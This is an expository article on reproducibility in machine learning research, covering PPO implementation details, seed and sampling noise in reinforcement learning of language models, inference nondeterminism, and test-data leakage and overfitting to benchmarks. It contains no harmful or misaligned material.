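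Some implementation details helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Normalizing the value network's targets was crucial on Half Cheetah and Humanoid but clearly harmful on Walker2d. Findings also differ between studies. Henderson and colleagues usually got the best results with ReLU or a variant of it, while Andrychowicz and colleagues found ReLU the worst activation and tanh the best. A recommendation from either study is therefore a good starting point, but it may not hold in another codebase.

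*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), an ICLR Blog Track post by Shengyi Huang and colleagues, covers this one algorithm (PPO). It lists 13 details that apply to every task, 9 for Atari games, 9 for robots, 5 for networks with memory and 1 for actions with several parts. Some are obscure, such as an optimizer setting that appears in neither the PPO paper nor the program's options. Another detail makes the agent press the fire button at the start of certain games, and apparently nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knows where it came from.

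Even versions of the official PPO code differ in their scores. On *Breakout*, the PPO paper reported a score of 274.8, a 2018 revision of the code scored 114.3, and the last version, from 2020, scored 409.3. Huang and colleagues use a score of about 400 on *Breakout* as a quick test of whether a PPO implementation matches the official version, and report that many public implementations fail it.

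### How two details move the score

#### Observation normalization

In a robot task, the policy's inputs have very different scales. Suppose a joint angle has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while a speed has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Without normalization, the speed will dominate the network's first layer only because its values are larger. The program therefore keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each input, subtracts the mean, and divides by the standard deviation. An angle of 0.4 and a speed of 7 both become 1.5. Many programs then clip the result to between −10 and 10.

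Andrychowicz and colleagues found observation normalization crucial on every task except Hopper. *NASDAQ* (2026), which presents a Q-learning method for similar tasks, compares results with and without it, using five seeds. In a stripped-down version of the method, normalization raised the Humanoid score from 4,977 to 9,658. The Half Cheetah score rose only from 16,233 to 16,374, and the Hopper score fell from 1,959 to 1,697. If a researcher normalized observations for a new method but not for its baseline, the new method could nearly double the baseline's Humanoid score through normalization alone.

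The effect of normalization layers also depends on the algorithm. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares PPO and SAC with and without two kinds of normalization layer. In PPO, the layers reduced the spread between runs or raised performance, but in SAC the spread generally stayed the same or grew.

#### Episodes that hit a time limit

A Half Cheetah episode stops after 1,000 steps even if the robot is running perfectly. The value network learns from targets, and the simplest target for one step is

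y = r + γ v(s′),

where r is the reward, v(s′) is the predicted value of the next situation, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If the episode has really ended, for example because a robot fell, there is no future reward and the target is just r. The question is what to do when the clock ran out.

Suppose the robot earns 4 points per step and γ is 0.99. Running forever would be worth 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400. The target at a time limit should therefore be 4 + 0.99 × 400 = 400, but a program that treats the limit as a real ending will use 4. The robot's position and speed may be the same as in the middle of the episode, and the input does not include the time, so the network learns some average of the two targets. The error also spreads to earlier steps, so a hundred steps before the limit, the remaining discounted rewards add up to about 254 instead of 400.

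In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues corrected the target in PPO and trained Hopper on episodes of only 200 steps. The resulting policy could hop for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time. In the study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, the correction made no difference, probably because episodes lasted 1,000 steps and few of those steps were close enough to the limit to matter. However, *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant gains on Ant and Half Cheetah with the same 1,000-step limit. The results may differ because its targets, unlike PPO's, use estimates of the value of individual actions, but neither study tested this.

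The corrected target may not always be right. If the aim is to travel as far as possible in 1,000 steps, the time limit is part of the task, and the agent should see how much time is left. When Pardo and colleagues gave the Hopper agent this information, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. The official PPO code treats time limits as real endings and does not show the agent the remaining time. Huang and colleagues considered this wrong but copied it to match the official results.

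### Do current libraries agree?

Most researchers now take PPO from a library instead of writing it themselves. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five popular PPO implementations on 56 Atari games, training five agents per game with matching hyperparameters. Half of the runs with Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL scored above a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou.

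Hundal and colleagues suspect critical bugs in the two weaker versions, but they examined only the code of the three stronger ones. Bugs may not be the cause of the weak results, because Tianshou's developers reported about 400 points on *Breakout*, as many as the official code, according to the table of published scores in the ICLR Blog Track post. The library may work well with its own settings and badly with the ones Hundal and colleagues gave it.

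The three stronger versions did about equally well overall but differed significantly on nine games. One cause was that Baselines used an older game library with a longer time limit on episodes. Its agents averaged 2.09 million points on *Atlantis*, compared with 0.88 and 0.95 million for the other two. With the same limit, Baselines scored 0.85 million. Matching the limit removed the significant differences on three games and left six unexplained.

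Some of those six results may be due to chance. In 56 tests at the 5% level, about three will be significant even if nothing differs. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, a standard and rather strict correction, leaves only *Chopper Command* significant. Baselines scored about 900 on that game, and the other two scored between 5,500 and 6,100. Five runs per game are too few to rule out real differences in the other five games.

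Hundal and colleagues also repeated an earlier study of DDPG settings on Half Cheetah using a different library. A batch size of 128 was still the best, but the study's other two conclusions did not hold up. The largest network no longer beat a medium-sized one, and leaving rewards unscaled was no longer better than scaling them. Neither result reversed, though, and with five runs the lack of a clear winner is weaker evidence than the paper's description of these conclusions as "flipped" suggests. Still, Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers, published between 2017 and 2024, whose authors had assumed that such libraries were interchangeable.

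### Confounders or part of the method?

Whether implementation details are a problem depends on what a paper claims. If it claims that a program trains robots to walk well, the details are part of the program and help explain its success. But when a paper claims that clipping works better than a KL limit, using reward scaling in only one of the two programs is a confounder, because reward scaling affects the score but isn't part of clipping.

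Schulman and colleagues wanted PPO to be simpler than TRPO and to work with more kinds of network, as well as to achieve higher scores. The results of Engstrom and colleagues don't contradict the first two aims. Researchers also can't always give two algorithms the same additions. TRPO's policy update has no learning rate to lower, so Engstrom and colleagues had to invent a changing KL limit as a substitute.

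The usual remedy is an ablation, in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure how much the score drops. A well-run ablation can establish that a component helps in a particular program, with particular tasks and settings. It can mislead if researchers don't retune the program after removing a component, as with the score of −0.39 for PPO without clipping. It can also mislead when components interact. On Humanoid, replacing PPO's update rule with TRPO's lowers the score by 88 points without the additions but raises it by 224 with them. An ablation would therefore suggest that PPO's rule was harmful if it started from the full program, but useful if it started from the minimal one.

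Testing every combination avoids this, but the number of combinations doubles with each component. Four components give 16 and nine give 512. A robot task involves 22 of the 37 PPO details, which would give about 4.2 million combinations if each detail were either on or off. Andrychowicz and colleagues sampled combinations at random instead, but they still trained 250,000 agents, which few laboratories can do.

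Researchers can reduce the number of runs by treating all the additions as one component. To evaluate a new algorithm, they then need four sets of runs: the new algorithm and the baseline, each with and without the additions. That is twice as many as they would run anyway, and it would have been enough to show that most of PPO's lead over TRPO did not come from clipping. They still need to know what the additions are, which is difficult when a library spreads them over many files. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend listing every detail in the paper and keeping each version of an algorithm in a single file, so that readers can compare two versions line by line.

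## Noise and implementation in reinforcement learning of language models

Since 2025, much reinforcement learning research has trained language models to reason instead of simulated robots to run. The policy is the language model, and each action adds one token, a word or part of a word, to an answer. For each training problem, typically a mathematics question with a known solution, the program samples several answers, scores them automatically, and adjusts the weights so that the good answers become more probable. The most common algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, it calculates the advantage of answer i by comparing it with the other answers to the same question:

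Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σᵣ.

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, and r̄ and σᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight answers earn 1 for being right and the other six earn 0, the right answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and training with a clipped objective like PPO's makes tokens more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

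### Questions, answers and training runs

Researchers often test such models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 questions a year. One question is worth 3.3 points out of 100. If a model answers each question once and has an accuracy of p, the standard error on N questions is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N).

With p = 0.5 and N = 30, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points. The model could easily score 10 points higher or lower on another exam of the same difficulty.

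This error has two parts, which Wang (2025) separates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Let pᵢ be the chance that the model solves question i. Then

p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first term comes from the choice of questions, since another exam might contain more questions that the model usually answers correctly. The second comes from sampling, since the same model can solve a question on one attempt and fail on the next. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the second term.

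Suppose model A solves half of the 30 questions with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and model B's probability is 5 percentage points higher on every question. The table shows how precisely a test measures that gap.

| Questions for A and B | Answers per question | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 1 | 12.9 points |
| Different | 32 | 10.4 points |
| Same | 1 | 7.7 points |
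| Same | 32 | 1.4 points |

Using the same questions helps because their difficulty cancels out when one subtracts A's score from B's on each question. The example is favourable, since real improvements are larger on some questions than on others. But Wang finds that the noise from sampled answers usually exceeds the noise from questions in such paired comparisons, so averaging over more answers helps. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between a typical pair of models has to be 11 points to be significant with separate questions and single answers, but only 2 to 4 points with paired questions and averaged answers.

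The third source of noise is the training run, and only more runs reduce it, as Knopov and Shvai pointed out.

### Which published gains survived a common test

Hardly any two papers tested their models in the same way. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists models that were tested with anywhere from 1 to 64 answers per AIME question and a maximum answer length of anywhere from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. To measure the noise, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 seeds each on AIME 2024, on 40 questions from another competition (AMC 2023) and on the 500 problems in MATH500. The seeds changed only the sampled answers.

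Scores varied across seeds by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. Hochlehnert and colleagues call these figures standard deviations, but the figures are more likely to be the gaps between the best and worst seeds, because independent answers to 30 questions can't have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. In the later tests with ten seeds, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 were at most 8.9 points. Either way, a single pass through the exam is weak evidence of a gain of a few points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten passes.

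They then retested published models on the same software and type of hardware, using the best sampling settings for each model. The models below were all made by further reinforcement learning on R1-Distill, which has 1.5 billion weights. The figures are means and standard deviations over ten seeds for AIME and three for MATH500.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
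| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The reported gains for the Open-RS models were 10 to 15% on several tests, but none of the three was significantly better than R1-Distill. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. They attribute FastCuRL's smaller gain on AIME 2025 to overfitting to the older exam, though test questions in the training data could also explain it.

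The distinction between FastCuRL and DeepScaleR seems too sharp. FastCuRL scored higher on three of the six tests in the full comparison. Its gain of 4.7 points on AIME 2025 is about 2.3 standard errors, but that counts only the noise from sampled answers and not from the choice of questions or the training run, so the gain is not strong evidence for FastCuRL either. The retest covers one trained model per method, so it can't show whether a second training run would have done as well.

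Gains were much larger when reinforcement learning started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Open Reasoner Zero raised the MATH500 score of a base model with 7 billion weights from 64.6 to 83.9 and its AIME 2024 score from 3.3 to 19.7. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, also produced large gains. OpenThinker, which learned from a stronger model's solutions, scored 26.0 on AIME 2025, against 7.3 for the instruction-following version of its starting model. Sampling noise cannot plausibly explain either result. Smaller gains are harder to judge, and some papers also mismeasured the starting model's score.

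### How much training runs differ

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026) used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to train a model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The seed set the order of the examples and the initial values of the small set of weights that training adjusted. The study found training variance to be about twice the sampling error.

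*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports a sampling error of ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between runs, 4.4 points, is about 2.5 times as large. This ratio is very uncertain because, with three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Part of the difference between runs came from formatting. In the worst run, 41% of the answers lacked the final line specified in the prompt, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.

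Still, the control run took few resources and led the researchers to drop five conclusions they had already written down. They would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points.

In reinforcement learning, the variation in scores between runs depends heavily on the model. Liu and colleagues trained MiniCPM5-2B-Base with GRPO five times, each time on a different random selection of 2,048 problems. The average score on six mathematics tests ranged from 24.65 to 34.67. They sampled 32 answers to each of 297 questions, so sampling noise can explain a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points. In the two lowest-scoring runs, the model had learned to write very short answers, averaging 652 and 831 tokens. Three runs of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same recipe scored between 22.93 and 23.25. All other random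 choices in training used one default seed, so these ranges may understate the full variation between runs.

Other papers report less variation than the first of these models showed. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged between 49.50 and 50.22 across six tests, although their scores on AIME 2024 ranged from 24.17 to 26.46. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a small model to locate items on a computer screen, reports ranges of 0.4 to 0.9 points on three tests. Its three runs started from the same weights, and sharing a starting point is probably one reason why language models often vary less than simulated robots, whose policies start from random weights. But the three runs in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) had a standard deviation of 12 points on one task and 5 or 6 on two others, and the paper reports the mean instead of the best run.

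### Averaging over long and short answers

The implementation details of GRPO matter as much as those of PPO, and some of them are new. One is how the program averages the loss when answers have different lengths. Let Lᵢₜ be the clipped term for token t of answer i, |yᵢ| the number of tokens in that answer, and G the number of answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets out two versions:

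GRPO: (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ Lᵢₜ

DAPO: (1/Σᵢ|yᵢ|) Σᵢ Σₜ Lᵢₜ

The first averages within each answer and then over answers. The second, from a later variant called DAPO, averages over all tokens at once.

Suppose two wrong answers have the same advantage, but one has 500 tokens and the other 5,000. In the first version, each token of the long answer is penalised a tenth as much. Right answers are reinforced more strongly per token when they are short. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a model therefore drifts towards short answers if it is mostly right and towards long ones if it is mostly wrong. It considers the effect minor in GRPO and larger in a related algorithm, GSPO. In the experiments on optimal reasoning length, one small model's wrong answers did become longer than its right ones under the first version.

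The second version has a different bias, as *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out. If four right answers have 500 tokens each and four wrong ones have 1,500, the wrong answers supply three quarters of the tokens and dominate the update. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that averaging over tokens consistently gave longer answers, but not necessarily more accurate ones.

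Papers don't always make clear which version of GRPO they used. The "unmodified" GRPO baseline of Liu and colleagues averages over all tokens, as DAPO does, and limits the probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28 instead of a symmetric range. Two papers can therefore both report beating GRPO when their baselines are different algorithms.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. Often it doesn't, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the differences to rounding.

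Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the program adds numbers, so a user's answer depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation for this variation, that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, because the operations a language model normally uses to produce text give identical results when repeated on identical input.

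To measure the effect, the company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The proposed fix is to rewrite the operations so that they add numbers in the same order for any batch size. With this change, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the change and 26 without it.

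*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size or the number or type of graphics processors altered models' answers, and that these differences can change their scores. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the rest of the reasoning. Nagarajan and colleagues saw the same cascading effect in *Breakout*.

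In the *Sober Look* experiments, one model's score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. That range probably overstates the effect of hardware. If each score was an average over ten seeds, as in most of the paper's tests, the highest and lowest of the five would differ by four or five points from sampling alone.

Making a model's output deterministic doesn't make a small test more informative. If a model gives one fixed answer to each of 30 questions and gets half right, its score still has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

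### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Rounding can also disrupt training. Most systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute the updates. Both load the same weights but order and round their calculations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Training therefore uses answers from a slightly different policy, although the algorithm is designed for answers from the current one.

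The usual fix is to reweight each token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the ratio k = p/q, where p is the probability that the trainer gives the token and q is the probability that the sampler gave it. If p is 0.30 and q is 0.25, the token counts 1.2 times as much. Programs often cap the ratio, at 2 in the code that Liu and colleagues used, so that a few tokens can't dominate an update. The correction is incomplete because it adjusts only for the token's own probability, while the trainer and sampler also assign different probabilities to the text before it.

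Thinking Machines compared three training runs on mathematics problems that handled the mismatch between sampler and trainer differently. When the mismatch was left uncorrected, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the company corrected for the mismatch by reweighting, and also when it eliminated the mismatch by making the sampler and trainer agree exactly. With one run per condition, the comparison shows that the mismatch can ruin training but not how often it does.

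Another option, which takes less compute, is to use a more precise number format. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) attributes the mismatch to BF16, the standard 16-bit format for training language models, which covers a very wide range of values but keeps few digits. FP16 uses the same amount of memory and is eight times as precise, but covers a narrower range. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists another fix for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. The program records which parts the sampler used and makes the trainer use the same ones.

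### Gains that hold across seeds

Some modest gains persist when training is repeated. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares a new method, VEPO, with GRPO using three paired seeds at each of two model sizes. VEPO scored 1.9 to 2.4 points higher in all six pairs, while the standard deviation between runs of the same method was 0.4 to 0.6 points.

Repeating training can also show which part of a claim is sound. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trains a variant of GRPO that gives more credit to unusual correct solutions. In the main experiment, the variant raised single-answer accuracy on AIME questions by 1.0 point. With two other seeds, accuracy fell by 0.1 and 0.5 points, so there is no good evidence of a gain. But the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts rose in all three runs, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. A paired t-test on those differences gives p = 0.03.

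The method of Liu and colleagues, which gives more credit to tokens where the model hesitated, beat GRPO in all eight pairs of runs, by an average of 6.55 points on MiniCPM and 4.75 on Qwen. The improvement looks real for MiniCPM, but the evidence is weaker for Qwen, where the three pairs alone give p = 0.083. The reason for the improvement is less certain, because models trained with the method also wrote answers two to three times as long. Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the effect of the credit rule from that of length.

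Researchers can also check a finding by changing the implementation. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on only right answers with training on only wrong ones. Length bias could distort this comparison, but the trends stayed the same when the researchers repeated it with a version of GRPO that reduces the bias.

Other properties can vary less than accuracy between runs. In the Greek study, all three runs reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, while accuracy varied by 7.7 points.

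## How information about the test data leaks into a model

Chance differences between runs can favour either method, and averaging over more runs reduces them. Leakage is a false link between inputs and target that exists in the test data but not in the population the paper is about. It therefore usually raises the score, and averaging over more runs makes the inflated score more precise without correcting it.

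*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reports of leakage from 17 fields and sorts the errors into eight types. Four let the model learn from the test data, one involves features the model shouldn't have, and three involve test data that differ from the cases a study makes claims about.

### Test data that the model has already seen

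The crudest error is to have no separate test set. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained eight small networks on MNIST-1D, a simplified version of the MNIST handwritten digits. The networks averaged between 54% and 65% accuracy on separate test data. When they trained the same networks directly on the test data, all eight scored 100%.

A second error is to process all the data before splitting it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a researcher repeats their records until each appears 19 times, so that there are as many ill rows as healthy ones. If the researcher then puts a random fifth of the rows into the test set, practically every ill patient in the test data also appears in the training data. The model can score well by recognising individual patients. The researcher should split the data first and then repeat records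 only within the training data.

Using the test data to fill in missing values is an error of the same type, and it is one of the errors that Kapoor and Narayanan found in research on predicting civil wars. Some errors of this type are nearly harmless. If a program subtracts a mean calculated from all 10,000 rows instead of the 8,000 training rows, the inputs will hardly change.

Duplicates can put the same example in both the training and test data, even if the researcher does everything in the right order. If a fifth of the test photographs have a copy in the training data, and the model gets all of those right but only 70% of the others, its measured accuracy will be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%, six points too high. Duplicates can also distort comparisons between models, because a model that memorises more of its training data gains more from them.

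The fourth error is to choose the model's features using all the data, including the test data. This can produce almost perfect scores from pure noise.

### A 3% error rate on random labels

The classic demonstration comes from *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, in a passage that devmacrile quotes in a public script. It uses 50 samples, 25 in each of two classes, with 5,000 features per sample. The features are random numbers unrelated to the classes, so every classifier has a true error rate of 50%.

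The researcher first picks the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the class labels across all 50 samples. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier then gives each new sample the class of the most similar training sample. To measure the classifier's error, the researcher uses five-fold cross-validation, which divides the samples into five groups of ten. Each group serves once as test data while the other four serve as training data. Over 50 simulations, the average cross-validation error was 3%.

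In this cross-validation, the ten test samples helped to choose the features, so information about them leaks into the classifier even though it never trains on them.

With 50 samples, the correlation between a random feature and the labels has a standard deviation of about 1/√49, or 0.14. About 2% of the 5,000 features, or 100, will have a correlation above 0.29 by chance. The selected features therefore all have correlations of roughly 0.29 or more, with an average of about 0.34. At that average, the two classes differ by about 0.7 standard deviations on each selected feature.

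A difference of 0.7 on one feature would not separate the classes, but the classifier compares samples by their squared distance, which sums the squared differences over 100 features. Measured in units of a feature's variance within a class, the squared distance between two samples from the same class averages about 2 per feature, or 200 in total. For samples from different classes, each feature adds a further 0.7² ≈ 0.5, bringing the total to about 250. Individual squared distances vary by only about 30 around these averages, so a sample's nearest neighbour is nearly always from its own class.

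The selected features also correlate with the labels in the test group, because the researcher chose features that happened to separate all 50 samples. In the textbook's check on a random set of ten samples, the selected features had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the labels, whereas the average on new data would be 0.

Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation*, a set of lecture notes, works through a similar example with simulated genes and gives the correct order:

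1. Divide the samples into groups.
2. Set one group aside, and select the features using only the others.
3. Train the classifier on those other groups with the selected features.
4. Measure the error on the group set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every group and average the errors.

In the Stanford simulation, this gives an error close to 50%. Cross-validation then measures how well the whole procedure works, including the feature selection, even though each round selects a somewhat different list of features. The same rule applies to every other step that learns from the data.

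The error grows with the number of features per sample. With 5,000 samples instead of 50, the 100 features that correlate best by chance would have correlations starting at only about 0.03, and selecting them too early would do much less damage. The mistake is therefore most dangerous in fields such as genetics, where a study may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen people.

### Features and test data that don't match real use

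A model can also learn from a feature that won't be available when the model is used, or that makes the task pointless. The column of blood-pressure drugs described earlier is an example from a published study. Whether a feature is legitimate depends on when someone will use the prediction. The length of a hospital stay is a reasonable input for estimating the final bill, but not for predicting on the day of admission whether a patient will survive. Kapoor and Narayanan don't divide this type of leakage any further, because judging whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the particular field.

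The last three types concern the choice of test data. Temporal leakage occurs when a model meant to predict the future trains on data from after the test period. For example, if a researcher forecasting daily electricity demand splits the days at random, the training data may include a Monday and a Wednesday while the Tuesday between them is in the test set. The model can then estimate Tuesday's demand from both neighbours, but in real use Wednesday's demand would not be available yet. The test days should all come after the training days.

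Dependence between samples causes a similar problem. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted gene mutations from images of tissue, with images from the same patients in both the training and the test data. The study made a claim about new patients but tested the model on patients whose images it had been trained on. Putting all of a patient's images in either the training data or the test data avoids this problem. The same applies to families of related proteins. If the model is meant to track known patients, however, the original split may be fine.

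The final type of leakage is a biased test sample. In one study of autism diagnosis, researchers left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to classify. If a fifth of all cases are borderline, and a model gets 95% of the clear cases right but only 60% of the borderline ones, its accuracy is 88%. A test without borderline cases would put its accuracy at 95%.

It's debatable whether this last error should count as leakage, because it gives the model no information about the test data and earlier work on leakage did not include it. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because, like the other types, it makes the estimate of performance too high for the population in question. Researchers can fix most of the other types by changing the code, but fixing a biased sample may require new data.

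### Looking at the test score too often

Even when researchers keep the training and test data strictly apart, they can leak information by checking the test score and changing the model in response. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) analyses this as adaptive overfitting. Each score reveals a little about the test labels, and the researcher's next decision carries that information into the model. The amount of overfitting depends on how many scores the researcher sees, how they use them and how large the test set is.

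If models guess at random on a test set of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, each model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If a researcher prepares 1,000 such models in advance, tests them all and reports the best, the expected score is 51.6% instead of 50%. This bias grows very slowly with the number of models, which is why *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) sees little cause for concern about models that researchers designed without looking at the test set.

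Someone who uses the scores can do much better. They can submit 1,000 sets of random answers, reverse every answer in the sets that score below 50%, and then take a majority vote on each question. Each set now scores slightly above 50%, by about 0.4 points on average. The vote combines these small advantages and scores about 60% on the test set, but its accuracy on new questions is still 50%. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) explains that, in general, this kind of attack can raise the score by an amount proportional to √(i/N) after i attempts on a test set of N examples.

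Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, to protect a test set from such use. It compares a model's results on the training data with its results on the test set. If the two are close, the researcher learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the researcher gets a score with random noise added. Researchers can then reuse the test set for a very large number of checks, as long as they don't overfit too often. Most benchmarks still report scores without this protection.

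#### How much overfitting happens in practice

In 2014, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of the problem, since scores often fell when the organisers switched from the public test set to the private one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs and colleagues (2019), systematically compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy, however, the two scores mostly differed by less than two points, in either direction. Five had larger gaps, but each had an obvious flaw. One split its data non-randomly, three had a public or private test set of about 200 examples or fewer, and one had about 4,000 examples from only seven people.

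The competitions showed some overfitting. The gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance alone would produce, especially among the top 10% of submissions, but only about one point in the largest competitions. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting. The earlier impression may have come partly from changes in rank. When hundreds of entries have almost the same score, a little noise can move an entry many places without any overfitting.

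Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested for overfitting by building new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used for almost ten years. They followed the original instructions as closely as they could, down to the sources of the photographs and the labelling process. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The drop has three possible parts:

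drop in accuracy = adaptive overfitting + harder images + sampling error.

Sampling error accounts for at most about one point of the drop, because the new ImageNet test set has 10,000 images. To separate the other two possible causes, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. If repeated use of the test set had caused the drop, recent models should have lost more than old ones, because their designers had more test results to learn from. But AlexNet, an early neural network, lost 12.5 points, falling from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best recent model lost 10.7, falling from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models barely changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

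The new images were therefore probably harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces this to how they were selected. Recht and colleagues had asked about ten people per image whether it matched its label, and chose new images with the same level of agreement as the old ones. But the new images came from a pool of mostly worse matches, so high agreement on a new image was more likely to be due to chance. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 people about each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they found that only 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points, so adaptive overfitting could explain little of the drop.

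#### Tuning directly on the test set

In October 2026, Fregonara and colleagues reported the most direct experiment on what happens when researchers choose hyperparameters on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each repetition, they trained one network with 30 random combinations of hyperparameters and selected the best combination twice, once by validation score and once by test score. The gain from choosing on the test set is the difference between the test scores of the two selected models. The table gives the range of this gain over eight networks, in percentage points, for three of the benchmarks. MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing.

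| Benchmark | Average gain from tuning on the test set | Standard deviation between repetitions | Repetitions with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 41% |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 13% |

In nearly all the repetitions with no gain, the same settings had the best validation score and the best test score. Tuning all the networks on the test set also hardly changed their rankings, though on MRPC two adjacent networks with almost equal scores swapped places. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the effect is small compared with other noise, and that researchers should feel free to admit to tuning on the test set. The practice is common. The official ImageNet example in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, keeps the version of the model that scores best on the same data that researchers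 use for the final result.

Tuning on the test set does more harm than comparing the gain with the noise suggests. Averaging over 30 repetitions reduces a standard deviation of 1.4 points to about 0.3, but leaves a gain of 1.2 points unchanged. The rankings are also reliable only if everyone tunes the same way. On MRPC, the best network scored 86.23% when tuned without the test set. The second-best scored 85.96% when tuned that way and 87.13% when tuned on the test set, so it would have ranked first if it alone had been tuned on the test set.

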